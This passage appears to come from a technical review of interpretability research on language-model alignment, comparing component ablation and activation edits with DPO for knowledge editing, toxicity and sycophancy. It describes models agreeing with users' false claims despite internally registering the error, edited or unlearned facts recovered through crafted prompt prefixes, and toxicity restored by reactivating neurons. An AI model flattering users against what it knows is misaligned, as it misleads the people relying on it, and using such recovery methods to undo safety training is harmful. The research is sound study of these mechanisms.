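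Holmov and colleagues also kept the mask in place while making new ROME edits, and the success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent. They conclude that edits depend on the weights that the mask deletes. But more than a third of edits succeeded without those weights, so it must be possible to edit many facts through other weights. They don't report a comparison with a random mask of the same size, which would show how much of the drop comes from editing a damaged layer.

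### Does the edit work by capturing attention?

Holmov and colleagues propose that an edit writes an unusually strong signal at the subject, and that later attention layers respond to it so heavily that they stop retrieving the old fact. They call this overattention. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit raised the edited layer's direct contribution to the answer's logit from 0.13 to 4.55, and later attention layers also made large contributions. In Llama-3.2, the edited layer changed less, but attention contributions rose sharply in layers 19 to 21. The mask removed these increases and kept most MLP contributions close to those of the original model.

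The evidence for a strong signal is convincing, but the evidence that it suppresses the old fact is weaker. Holmov and colleagues measured what the attention layers add to the answer's logit, not how much any head attends to the subject. Both methods write the new fact at the subject's last token, and only attention can carry it from there to the end of the prompt. Any successful edit would therefore increase attention's contribution to the new answer, even if the routes that recall the old fact were unchanged.

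Their main comparison also measures the new answer in the edited model against the old answer in the original model, so it does not show whether the old answer lost support. In one result that does track the old answer, the MLP layers edited by MEMIT in GPT-2 XL supported it more than they had before the edit. The edit therefore seems more likely to have outweighed the old answer, as in the third row of the example above, than to have suppressed it. Freezing the later attention patterns at their original values would help distinguish the two explanations.

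The Llama results need particular caution because the average probability of the new answer after a ROME edit was only about 0.0002. The edits mostly changed which of two very improbable words was more likely.

### Prompts that bring back the old answer

An edited model can also return to the old answer without any further change to its weights. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. In their example, an edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct correctly completes "The President of the United States is" with the new name, but gives the old one if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first. They tested three kinds of prefix: an encyclopedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question like the one in the example.

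In that model, ROME edits reverted on 55 per cent of prompts with a summary, 62 per cent with repetition and 38 per cent with a question. The figures for MEMIT were 53, 40 and 37 per cent. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, MEMIT edits reverted on 66 to 79 per cent. Xie and colleagues kept only prompts that had already caused a reversion with at least one of three editing methods, so these figures do not estimate how often edits fail in general.

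To find what brings the old answer back, they looked for attention heads in later layers whose output, read directly as a prediction, gave the old answer a probability above 10 per cent. They then zero-ablated those heads. The table gives the average probability of each answer on prompts with a prefix.

| Model and method | Old answer, heads intact | Old answer, heads ablated | New answer, heads intact | New answer, heads ablated |
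|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ROME | 57.2% | 35.6% | 16.5% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 56.9% | 37.4% | 15.7% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ROME | 57.8% | 36.5% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 57.5% | 32.4% | 12.2% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ROME | 55.7% | 40.0% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MEMIT | 55.0% | 37.3% | 13.8% | 22.2% |

The ablation helped in every case, but on average the old answer still scored higher than the edited one. The heads therefore cause part of the reversion, and something else in the model causes the rest.

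Much of this may not be recall. All three kinds of prefix are built from the old answer, so the model can copy it from the prompt, much as the name movers copy "Mary". Some of the ablated heads may be doing this copying. The mask experiments are better evidence that a fact survives, because their prompts don't mention the old answer.

### What further training does to hidden facts

Edited facts survive fine-tuning less well than facts from the original training. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that this may be because an edit sits in one layer while the fact it replaced is spread over several, which would make the edit easier to damage. Losing the edit does not always bring back the old answer. In one case from *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), fine-tuning removed the edited answer "Philadelphia", and the model then said "London" instead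 of the original "Paris".

Fine-tuning itself can also hide facts. In an experiment from *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), training on new facts cut a model's accuracy on old ones to 17 per cent. Part of the weight change acted on a direction shared by the facts' keys, and removing only that part restored accuracy to 100 per cent. After about 1,000 training steps, the same correction raised accuracy only from 55 to 91 per cent, so by then the rest of the weight change had caused some real loss.

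Xie and colleagues found that a model could still recall facts after training meant to remove them. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget information about chosen subjects by gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make the original text less probable. They then searched for strings of text that, when added to a question, made the model give the old answer. For the 50 questions where this worked, that answer had an average probability of 54 per cent. Removing selected directions from the output of certain attention heads, mostly in later layers, lowered it to 29 per cent. Training that changes many weights can therefore leave a fact recoverable, though neither of these experiments used DPO.

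## Toxic text: removing neurons compared with DPO

Research on toxic text, such as insults, slurs and obscenities, allows an unusually close comparison between removing components and training with DPO, because two groups used the same model, prompts and preference pairs. One group described what DPO changes inside the model, and the other measured how much of DPO's effect comes from a few neurons.

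### How researchers found toxic neurons

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 MLP neurons each. Each neuron $i$ has an input vector $k_i$, which determines when it activates, and an output vector $v_i$, which it adds to the residual stream:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

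Here $x$ is the stream entering the MLP layer, $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, and $f$ is a nonlinear function that turns negative inputs into small negative activations. A neuron with a negative activation adds its output vector with the sign reversed.

To find neurons that promote toxic text, Lee and colleagues first trained a probe, a linear classifier, on the last layer's residual stream, using 561,808 online comments labelled for toxicity. The probe classified 94 per cent of held-out comments correctly. Its weights form a direction $w$ in the stream. Lee and colleagues ranked every neuron by how closely its output vector points along $w$ and took the top 128. Many of the highest-ranked vectors raise the logits of curse words or insults.

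They tested these vectors on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke extremely toxic continuations, using an automated service to score toxicity from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.453. Subtracting a multiple of the top neuron's output vector from the last layer's residual stream lowered the score to 0.305, and subtracting the probe direction lowered it to 0.245. A version of the model trained with DPO scored 0.208. Both subtractions are forms of steering, and they chose the strengths so that perplexity was about the same as after DPO. Subtracting the probe direction, a single vector, therefore achieved 85 per cent of DPO's reduction, though the paper drew attention for a different result.

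### What DPO left in the weights

For DPO, Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. The preferred continuation in each pair was GPT-2's own. To get the rejected one, they used the probe to push GPT-2's activations towards toxicity as it generated the text.

DPO training barely changed the weights. Every parameter vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means an identical direction. The toxic neurons' output vectors were still there, but those neurons activated less on the 1,199 prompts. The residual stream reaching them had shifted in a consistent direction, away from the inputs that activate them. Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset and trace it to tiny changes in many earlier neurons.

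Most of those earlier neurons' output vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the offset. These shifts still contributed to the offset because the neurons' activations were negative. If a neuron's activation is −0.1, moving its output vector by −1 along some direction adds 0.1 to its output in that direction.

Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses toxic neurons without removing them. They also restored the toxicity by making a few of those neurons easier to activate, which is good evidence that the neurons remain usable. DPO lowers both the neurons' activation and the model's toxicity, but this does not show that the lower activation causes most of the fall in toxicity.

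### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested the causal claim in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025). They studied GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, and trained a new probe for each. The probes were 91 to 96 per cent accurate. They used the same prompts and preference pairs but a different toxicity classifier, Detoxify, so their scores cannot be compared with those above.

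Their main experiment used activation patching. In the original model, they set the toxic neurons' activations to the average values those neurons have after DPO, and let the other activations change in response. If DPO works mainly by quieting these neurons, patching them should lower the toxicity score almost as much as DPO does. They patched the 256 neurons whose output vectors align most closely with the probe direction. They also patched a smaller set of neurons, each with at least one toxic word among the ten tokens it promotes most.

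| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | After patching 256 neurons | Share of DPO's reduction | Smaller set: neurons and share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 59 neurons, 19.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 7 neurons, 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 3 neurons, 0.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 14 neurons, 0.6% |

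The toxic neurons therefore account for between 2.5 and 24 per cent of DPO's effect, with the highest figure coming from the model that Lee and colleagues studied. In GPT-2 medium, the 256 neurons are about 0.26 per cent of the total, so each contributes far more than an average neuron. Self-repair may hide some of their contribution, because later components could respond to the patch, but the original explanation still leaves out most of the effect.

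Patching measures how much these neurons contribute to DPO's effect, not how much removing them reduces toxicity. An earlier version of the study, *Beyond Toxic Neurons* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), tested removal in GPT-2 medium, using the 2024 scoring service. Zero-ablating all 128 toxic neurons lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.409, compared with 0.208 for DPO. Zero-ablating only the 36 with positive average activations lowered the score slightly more, to 0.398.

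Ablating more of the top-ranked neurons reduced toxicity less, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the signs of the neurons' activations. Most of the toxic neurons have small negative activations, so they add the reverse of a toxic vector and push the text slightly away from toxicity. Setting them to zero removes that push. Removal can therefore fail even when no backups take over, because it switches off neurons that were reducing toxicity.

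### The four groups of neurons

To find the rest of DPO's effect, Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron's output along the probe direction changed:

$$\Delta_i = \left(a_i^{\text{before}}\,v_i^{\text{before}} - a_i^{\text{after}}\,v_i^{\text{after}}\right)\cdot\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

A positive value means that the neuron adds less toxicity after DPO, or opposes toxicity more. Between 52 and 58 per cent of neurons had positive values, depending on the model, and the rest added more toxicity after DPO or opposed it less.

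The neurons that moved the right way fall into four groups, based on whether their output vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. The table shows how the neurons divide between the groups.

| Output vector | Activation before DPO | What DPO does to the activation | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
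| Towards toxicity | Positive | Lowers it | 6.9% | 25.4% | 28.8% | 29.7% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Makes it more negative | 39.1% | 24.4% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Raises it | 3.2% | 24.6% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Makes it less negative | 50.9% | 25.5% | 28.6% | 29.8% |

The quieted toxic neurons that Lee and colleagues described are in the top row. GPT-2 medium looks different because 87 per cent of its neurons have negative average activations, compared with about half in the other models.

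Patching all four groups of neurons to their values after DPO lowered toxicity to 0.139 in GPT-2 medium and 0.138 in Mistral, both lower than DPO's own scores. In Llama and Gemma, it lowered toxicity to 0.278 and 0.260, achieving 85 and 94 per cent of DPO's reduction. As a check, Yang and colleagues patched only the neurons whose values had moved the wrong way, and toxicity rose in every model, reaching 0.853 in GPT-2 medium.

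These results show that the shifts jointly reproduce most or all of DPO's effect. The four groups are less informative than they look, because the pattern within each group follows from how Yang and colleagues selected the neurons. The output vectors hardly change, so a neuron that points towards toxicity can add less along the probe direction only if its activation falls, and one that points away only if its activation rises. In an appendix, they report almost no correlation (0.001 to 0.004) between a neuron's shift and its alignment with the probe, and call the shifts "largely random". Random shifts would also produce four groups, of roughly equal size in a model like Llama. DPO contributes the small excess of helpful shifts over harmful ones.

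The patching also holds each neuron at one average value on every prompt, so it removes variation between prompts, as mean ablation does. Losing that variation does not seem to be what lowers toxicity, since the same kind of patch raised toxicity when applied to the wrong-way neurons. A cleaner control would patch the same neurons to their average values from before DPO.

### How tiny changes outweigh large ones

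Suppose a model has 200 toxic neurons and 100,000 others, and DPO makes the following changes along the toxic direction.

| Neurons | Number | Change in each | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic neurons | 200 | −0.05 | −10 |
| Others that move the right way | 55,000 | −0.004 | −220 |
| Others that move the wrong way | 45,000 | +0.004 | +180 |
| All neurons | 100,200 | | −50 |

Each toxic neuron changes 12.5 times as much as an ordinary one, but ordinary neurons still supply 40 of the 50 units of net reduction. Patching only the neurons whose changes contributed to the reduction would give a reduction of 230, which shows how a patch can produce a larger reduction than the training it copies.

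The example also helps explain why the study's versions report different figures. *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) attributes 31.8 per cent of the toxicity reduction to dampened toxic neurons, while *Beyond Toxic Neurons* gives 4.9 per cent. Both early figures are shares of the change along the probe direction in GPT-2 medium, whereas the range of 2.5 to 24 per cent refers to toxicity scores in four models. The two early figures also seem to cover different neurons. The 4.9 per cent includes only those among the 128 most toxic neurons whose positive activations fell, while the 31.8 per cent apparently includes every dampened neuron that points even slightly towards toxicity.

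How the neurons' contribution is measured matters as much as which neurons are chosen. In *Beyond Toxic Neurons*, patching the 36 toxic neurons with positive activations achieved about 18 per cent of DPO's reduction in the toxicity score, although their share of the projection was only 4.9 per cent. That is a share of the gross reduction, which is the total from neurons that lowered the projection, before subtracting the increases from neurons that raised it. In the example, the toxic neurons supply 4 per cent of the gross reduction (10 of 230) but 20 per cent of the net reduction (10 of 50). This may not be the only cause of the real gap, since projections also don't capture how later components respond.

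### Imitating DPO by editing activations

Yang and colleagues then tried to get DPO's effect without any training. Their edit changes activations by 1 per cent while the model runs and needs no information from a DPO-trained model. It weakens neurons that add to the toxic direction and strengthens neurons that oppose it:

$$a_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} 0.99\,a_i & \text{if } a_i\,(v_i\cdot w) > 0\\ 1.01\,a_i & \text{if } a_i\,(v_i\cdot w) < 0\end{cases}$$

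Yang and colleagues present this as four rules, one for each combination of signs, but the rules reduce to these two. They ranked the neurons by alignment with the probe and found the best balance between toxicity and text quality when they edited 55 per cent of them.

The edit has an advantage over DPO because its changes don't offset each other. In the example above, moving 55,000 neurons in the right direction by 0.001 each would lower the total by 55, slightly more than DPO's 50.

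| Model | Toxicity, DPO | Toxicity, edit | Log perplexity, DPO | Log perplexity, edit | F1, DPO | F1, edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.210 | 0.203 | 3.15 | 3.08 | 0.195 | 0.183 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.241 | 0.241 | 2.69 | 1.96 | 0.221 | 0.196 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.245 | 0.216 | 5.15 | 4.56 | 0.228 | 0.210 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.191 | 0.125 | 2.01 | 1.77 | 0.223 | 0.202 |

The edit reduced toxicity as much as DPO in Llama and more than DPO in the other three models. It also kept log perplexity close to the original model's, while DPO raised it. However, the F1 score, which measures how many words a continuation shares with the real Wikipedia text, was 6 to 11 per cent lower with the edit than with DPO. Yang and colleagues call this loss slight, but it appears in all four models, so their claim that the edit outperforms DPO holds only for toxicity and perplexity. Editing 80 per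 cent of the neurons cut Llama's toxicity to 0.045 and its F1 to 0.186.

A second version of the edit needs no probe. It finds a direction by subtracting the average embedding (the vector that represents a token at the model's input) of five friendly words, such as "hello" and "thanks", from that of five curse words. With 60 per cent of neurons edited along this direction, toxicity was lower than with DPO in Gemma and Mistral and slightly higher in the other two models. With 80 per cent edited, it was lower in all four, but Llama's log perplexity rose from 1.94 to 5.82, a roughly 48-fold increase in perplexity.

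Toxicity was higher in every model when Yang and colleagues changed activations by 5 per cent in half of the neurons than when they changed them by 1 per cent in 55 per cent of the neurons. In Mistral it was 0.264 instead of 0.125. If small changes simply added up, the larger change should have lowered toxicity much further. Yang and colleagues do not explain this result. The edit clearly lowers toxicity, but something other than a simple sum along the probe direction must affect how well it works.

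The comparison also somewhat favours the edit. Yang and colleagues tried the edit at several settings and highlighted the one that did best against DPO, apparently choosing it on the same prompts used for the comparison, while the table has only one DPO result for each model. A stronger or longer DPO run might have lowered toxicity further.

### Does a distributed effect require training?

The toxicity results support the claim that DPO adjusts many components together, and they show why removing a few hundred neurons is a poor substitute. But redundancy doesn't imply that training is needed, because an inference-time edit can also adjust many components together. One such edit changed more than half of a model's neurons without changing any weights, and it lowered toxicity at least as far as DPO did.

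This works because a single direction for toxicity determines which way to push each of the many neurons. Lee and colleagues had already come close to DPO by subtracting such a direction, without choosing any neurons.

Some theoretical work suggests that DPO and steering are more alike than they seem. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) offers a proof that one step of gradient descent on a preference loss is equivalent to steering, with the learning rate as the steering strength. However, the proof moves the activations themselves along the gradient, while real training changes weights that all prompts share. It also uses a simpler loss than DPO's, with no reference model. *MetaSteer* (2026) approximates DPO's effect on activations as one added direction, and it treats the limits more carefully. The identity behind its approximation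 compares single next tokens, so for whole answers it is exact only at the position where the preferred and rejected answers first differ. A fixed direction also cannot represent changes that depend on context.

DPO still has one practical advantage in that it needs only pairs of answers, whereas the editor needs a direction that represents the behaviour. That direction may be much harder to find when the behaviour is less closely tied to particular words than toxicity is.

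The experiments probably favour the edit because their preference pairs were built around a single direction. Lee and colleagues used a toxicity probe to generate the rejected answers. Yang and colleagues used the same pairs for all four models, so Llama, Gemma and Mistral were also trained on text generated by GPT-2. Human preference data covering many kinds of harm might lead DPO to make changes that one direction captures less well. The models are also fairly small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the prompts come from a single collection.

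Toxicity may not be a single direction. In GPT-2 medium, Yang and colleagues separated three directions, roughly for obscenities, mild insults and sexual terms. About 75 per cent of output vectors pointed towards at least one of these directions and away from another. Because the neurons no longer fell into consistent groups, Yang and colleagues kept the single probe. Their account therefore describes only changes along that probe, and a neuron that counts as helpful there may promote another kind of toxic text.

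The choice of classifier also affects measured toxicity. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) tested edits without gradient training on five models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They scored the results with two safety classifiers because they found that relying on one tends to underestimate toxicity. They identified early layers as toxic in TinyLlama and late layers in Llama-3.2-3B. After small weight edits to MLP layers, the share of responses that one classifier flagged fell by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in Llama-3.2-3B. After similar edits to attention layers, it rose by 4.6 and 3.6 points. Beniwal and Singh suggest that disrupting attention may trigger refusals that the classifier counts as toxic, in which case the score rose without the text becoming more toxic.

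## Sycophancy: removing heads compared with DPO

Toxicity often shows in single words, which may be why one direction was enough to reduce it. Sycophancy is harder to locate, because whether "Yes, that's right" is sycophantic depends on what the user believes and whether that belief is true. If separate attention heads carry these two kinds of information, removing the heads that carry the user's belief should make a model less sycophantic, and removing the heads that register errors should make it more sycophantic. Three studies from 2026 removed heads associated with sycophancy, and differences in the information those heads carried explain why the results look inconsistent.

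### Ten heads and a doubtful label

Jain and colleagues also ablated attention heads in Gemma-2-9B-it. They wrote prompts that gave the model a persona for each of their three varieties of sycophancy, zeroed heads while the model read them, and measured the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities with and without the heads. Of 96 heads in six layers, 26 mattered more for agreement out of warmth than for the other two varieties, and no head mattered specifically for either of those. Attention patterns were a poor guide to a head's effect. The head whose attention shifted most under the personas, in layer 26, made almost no difference when removed.

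Removing the ten leading heads together had between 1.6 and 4.4 per cent of the effect of zeroing a whole layer, depending on the variety of sycophancy. Jain and colleagues take this as evidence that the computation is distributed. They also label pairs of heads by comparing the effect of removing both with the sum of the effects of removing each alone. These are some of their results for agreement out of warmth.

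| Heads removed | Joint effect (KL) | Sum of separate effects | Ratio | Their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, heads 9 and 3 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 1.74 | Synergistic |
| Layer 22, heads 10 and 11 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.24 | Strongly redundant |
| Layer 22, head 9, and layer 18, head 5 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.28 | Strongly redundant |
| Layer 22, head 3, and layer 18, head 5 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.16 | Strongly redundant |

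The labels are the reverse of what the joint-removal test would give, since in that test spare capacity makes the loss from removing components together larger than the sum of their separate losses. For example, removing heads 10 and 11 of layer 22 together had an effect of 0.004, but removing head 11 alone had an effect of 0.011. If head 10 were a backup for head 11, removing it as well would have increased the effect. More likely, the two heads push the output in roughly opposite directions, so removing both changes it little.

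The ratio cannot support either label, because KL divergence is not proportional to the change in logits. For a small change $v$ in the logits,

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(v)$$

where the variance runs over the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Doubling the change therefore quadruples the KL divergence. If removing heads A and B changes the logits by $v_A$ and $v_B$, and the two changes simply add, then

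$$\frac{\text{KL}_{AB}}{\text{KL}_A + \text{KL}_B} \approx 1 + \frac{2\operatorname{Cov}(v_A, v_B)}{\operatorname{Var}(v_A) + \operatorname{Var}(v_B)}$$

Suppose each of two heads has an effect of 0.01 alone. If they change the logits identically, the joint effect is 0.04 and the ratio is 2. If their changes are unrelated, the joint effect is 0.02 and the ratio is 1. If their changes are exactly opposite, the joint effect and the ratio are both 0. None of these cases involves a backup or any other interaction between the heads. Every pair in the table has a ratio between 0 and 2, so adding the heads' separate changes to the logits could explain them all.

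If the effects of ten heads simply add, the ratio can be anywhere from 0 to 10. The ratios for the ten leading heads were between 0.96 and 1.48, and those for the six heads that Jain and colleagues prioritised were between 0.17 and 0.24. Jain and colleagues conclude that these six compensate for each other almost entirely when all six are ablated, but a head whose output is zero cannot compensate for anything.

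The squaring also lowers the figure of 1.6 to 4.4 per cent. A set of heads that caused a fifth of a change in logits would account for about a twenty-fifth, or 4 per cent, of the KL divergence, although this approximation is rough for a change as large as zeroing a layer. KL divergence also has no sign, so it does not show whether the model's reply became more or less sycophantic.

### Removing the heads that carry the user's opinion

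*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test by measuring agreement itself. The researchers gave three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters multiple-choice science questions from MMLU, a standard benchmark. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user named a wrong option, as in "I believe the answer is (B)".

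They also wrote a version in which the user gives no opinion and two options swap labels. The model's answer changes there too, but only because the right answer has a new letter. A head that matters only when the user gives an opinion probably carries that opinion, while one that matters in both versions probably retrieves the answer.

To find these heads, Chen and colleagues copied each head's activation at the last token from the plain prompt into the other two prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the user's opinion began to affect the last token around layer 12, but the model did not settle on an answer until layer 17. Copying the activations of several heads in the earlier layers restored the right answer on prompts with an opinion but had little effect on prompts with swapped labels. Chen and colleagues call these opinion heads.

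These heads seem to point to the option the user chose without containing the answer. Chen and colleagues copied the outputs of opinion heads and answer-retrieval heads into an unrelated question, and an opinion head's output raised the probability of the original wrong answer about a fifth as much as an answer-retrieval head's did.

They then zeroed opinion heads cumulatively, starting with those that improved accuracy most when removed alone. Zeroing a small set removed most of the sycophantic agreement in Llama, with minimal loss of accuracy on plain prompts. The table gives the effects of zeroing single heads, in percentage points, and the sycophancy that remained after patching several heads together. Before any intervention, sycophancy and plain-prompt accuracy were both 100 per cent because of how Chen and colleagues chose the questions.

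| Model | Most accuracy gained despite a wrong opinion, one head zeroed | Most plain accuracy lost, one head zeroed | Sycophancy after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 points | 6 points | 13.5% with 4 heads |
| Mistral-7B | 16.0 points | 4.9 points | 18.6% with 10 heads |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.8 points | 5.3 points | 23.0% with 10 heads, 13.1% with 20 |

Zeroing is the more practical edit because patching requires activations from a prompt without the opinion. But zeroing also removes whatever else a head does, which explains the loss of plain accuracy.

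In Llama, a few of the 1,024 heads accounted for most of this kind of sycophancy. It clearly does not have many backup heads there, so the argument for training based on redundancy does not apply. Mistral and Gemma spread the opinion over more heads, but ten or twenty still accounted for most of the effect.

The opinion heads generalised well when the user stated an opinion in another form. Eight of the ten leading heads in Llama stayed the same in free-form trivia, in a second turn, and when the user described the answer without naming it. But when the user only expressed doubt by asking "Are you sure?", the overlap fell to four of ten, and several of the other heads seemed to suppress the model's original answer. Chen and colleagues used patching for these comparisons, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy caused by doubt alone would remain if the opinion heads were removed.

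The accuracy figures also cover only cases where the model knows the answer and the user gives either a wrong opinion or none. When the user is right and the model is wrong, an edit that hides the user's opinion could make the answer worse.

### Removing the heads that register errors

Pandey (2026) used a different contrast in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* and found heads with the opposite effect. In the sycophancy task, a user proposes an answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. The answer is false in one version of the prompt (e.g. the capital of Australia is Sydney) and true in the other. In a second task, the model judges whether a similar statement is true or false, with no user involved.

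For each head $h$ and each task, Pandey measured how much the head's output changes between the false and true versions:

$$w_h = \left\lVert W_O^{h}\left(\bar v_h^{\,\text{false}} - \bar v_h^{\,\text{true}}\right)\right\rVert$$

Here $\bar v_h$ is the head's average output before the matrix $W_O^h$ writes it to the residual stream. In a model with $N$ heads, Pandey listed the $\sqrt{N}$ highest-scoring heads for each task and kept those on both lists. Across twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the two lists shared 40 to 87 per cent of their heads.

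Both tasks compare a false claim with a true one, so the method should pick out heads that detect errors, whatever the model then tells the user. Chen and colleagues make this criticism, and Pandey's ablations support it. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing the 13 shared heads raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent. These heads had been reducing sycophancy, so an editor who removed them as "sycophancy heads" would have greatly increased it. Zeroing random heads shifted the difference between the logits for agreeing and disagreeing by only 0.22, compared with 3.91 for the shared heads.

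When the user's claim was a matter of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, zeroing the heads that ranked highly in all three tasks had small effects that differed in direction between models. This fits the view that these heads contribute to sycophancy mainly when the user makes a factual error.

Removing the heads barely changed Gemma's accuracy at judging statements, which went from 69 to 70 per cent. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference, not knowledge. But the same heads supposedly carry the error signal in both tasks, so removing them should have hurt the true-or-false judgements unless other parts of the model could supply the same information. The knowledge may therefore be redundant even though the deference is not. Pandey also cites unchanged accuracy in Qwen3-8B, but it was 50 per cent before and after, which is what guessing would score when half the statements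 are true.

Zeroing the shared heads in Qwen3-8B lowered sycophancy by 61 points, the opposite of the result in Gemma. But before the ablation, Qwen3-8B agreed with every mistaken user on the held-out questions, so any change in the rate had to be a decrease. The result is therefore weak evidence that the heads promote sycophancy in Qwen3-8B.

### Why the removal failed in two larger models

Mean-ablating the shared heads had little effect on two Llama models with 70 billion parameters. Sycophancy rose by 3.5 points in Llama 3.1 and 3 points in Llama 3.3, and neither rise was statistically distinguishable from the effect of removing random heads. But projecting out the direction that separates false user claims from true ones raised sycophancy by 10.5 points in Llama 3.1 and 27 points in Llama 3.3. Pandey also copied the shared heads' activations from prompts with true claims into prompts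 with false ones, which closed about 13 per cent of the difference in output in both models. Copying random heads' activations closed less than 1 per cent.

Pandey attributes the failure in Llama 3.1 to redundancy, citing the Hydra effect, and proposes that models become more redundant as they grow. A simpler explanation is that the method removed a smaller share of the heads, because it starts from about $\sqrt{N}$ heads, which is a smaller share in larger models.

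| Model | Shared heads | Share of all heads | Did mean ablation have a clear effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 of 208 | 6.3% | Yes |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 of 672 | 2.4% | Yes |
| Mistral-7B | 24 of 1,024 | 2.3% | Yes |
| Gemma-2-27B | 26 of 1,472 | 1.8% | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 57 of 5,120 | 1.1% | No |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51 of 5,120 | 1.0% | No |

Pandey would have had to ablate 320 heads in Llama to remove the same share as in Gemma-2-2B. If many heads each add a little to the error signal, removing 1 per cent of them will have little effect even if the other heads don't compensate. Projection ablation would succeed under either explanation, because it removes what every head has written along the direction.

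Size may not be the whole explanation, since 1.8 per cent of the heads was enough in Gemma-2-27B. But that model belongs to a different family, and the share of heads only roughly indicates how much of the signal they carry.

The failure is also less certain than it looks. In Llama 3.1, the confidence interval runs from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 17, which includes the 10.5-point rise from projection ablation. Pandey attributes the failure in Llama 3.3 to its starting rate of 3.5 per cent, which supposedly left little room for change. But removing heads that suppress sycophancy should raise the rate, and it had plenty of room to rise, as projection ablation showed.

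On another measure, mean ablation in Llama 3.3 gave −20.1 per cent for the shared heads and −3.4 per cent for random heads, with a p-value of 1.0. This result suggests a one-sided test, which cannot detect an effect in the unexpected direction. In a further experiment, intervening on the 51 shared heads in Llama 3.3 shifted the logit difference by 4.60, compared with 0.03 for random heads. Pandey describes this intervention as zeroing in the caption but as activation patching in the text. If the heads were zeroed, the rest of the model did not make up for their loss.

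The explanations make different predictions. If the effect depends on the size of the ablation, removing only the two or three best heads from Gemma-2-2B, about 1 per cent of the total, should have little effect, and removing several hundred of the highest-ranked heads from Llama should have a large one. Showing self-repair would require measuring how the direct effects of other heads change after the ablation, which Pandey does not report.

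### Training against sycophancy with DPO

Pandey also used DPO to make Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B less sycophantic, training them on 1,000 preference pairs built from trivia questions. When the user proposed a wrong answer, the preferred reply disagreed and gave the right answer, and the rejected reply agreed. When the user was right, the preferred reply agreed, so a model could not succeed by always disagreeing. Training used LoRA on two matrices in each attention layer, with $\beta$ set to 0.1. A sham version kept the prompts but drew the preferred and rejected replies at random from the same pool, which left no consistent preference to learn.

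To see whether the error signal survived, Pandey trained a probe to distinguish false from true user claims and tested it on statements with no user involved. The table gives its AUC (0.5 is chance).

| Model | Sycophancy before DPO | Sycophancy after DPO | AUC before | AUC after DPO | AUC after sham training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 2% | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52% | 28% | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

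After DPO, sycophancy fell sharply while the signal stayed almost the same. Both changes in AUC were within the 0.05 margin Pandey set in advance. In Gemma, though, the probe started not far above chance, and its AUC fell by 0.026, about 15 per cent of the amount by which it had exceeded chance.

The behavioural percentages are imprecise because the held-out set had only 50 questions. After DPO, Mistral agreed with one wrong answer instead of 14, and Gemma agreed with 14 instead of 26. Gemma's starting rate was 52 per cent here but 28 per cent in the zeroing experiment, a gap as large as DPO's effect on Gemma. The rate therefore depends heavily on the questions or the test conditions.

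Pandey does not report how sycophantic the sham-trained models were, so the sham control helps to show that the signal survived, but not how much of the fall in sycophancy came from the preferences. Pandey also does not report how often the trained models still agreed with users who were right, which would show whether the models had simply come to disagree with users more often in general.

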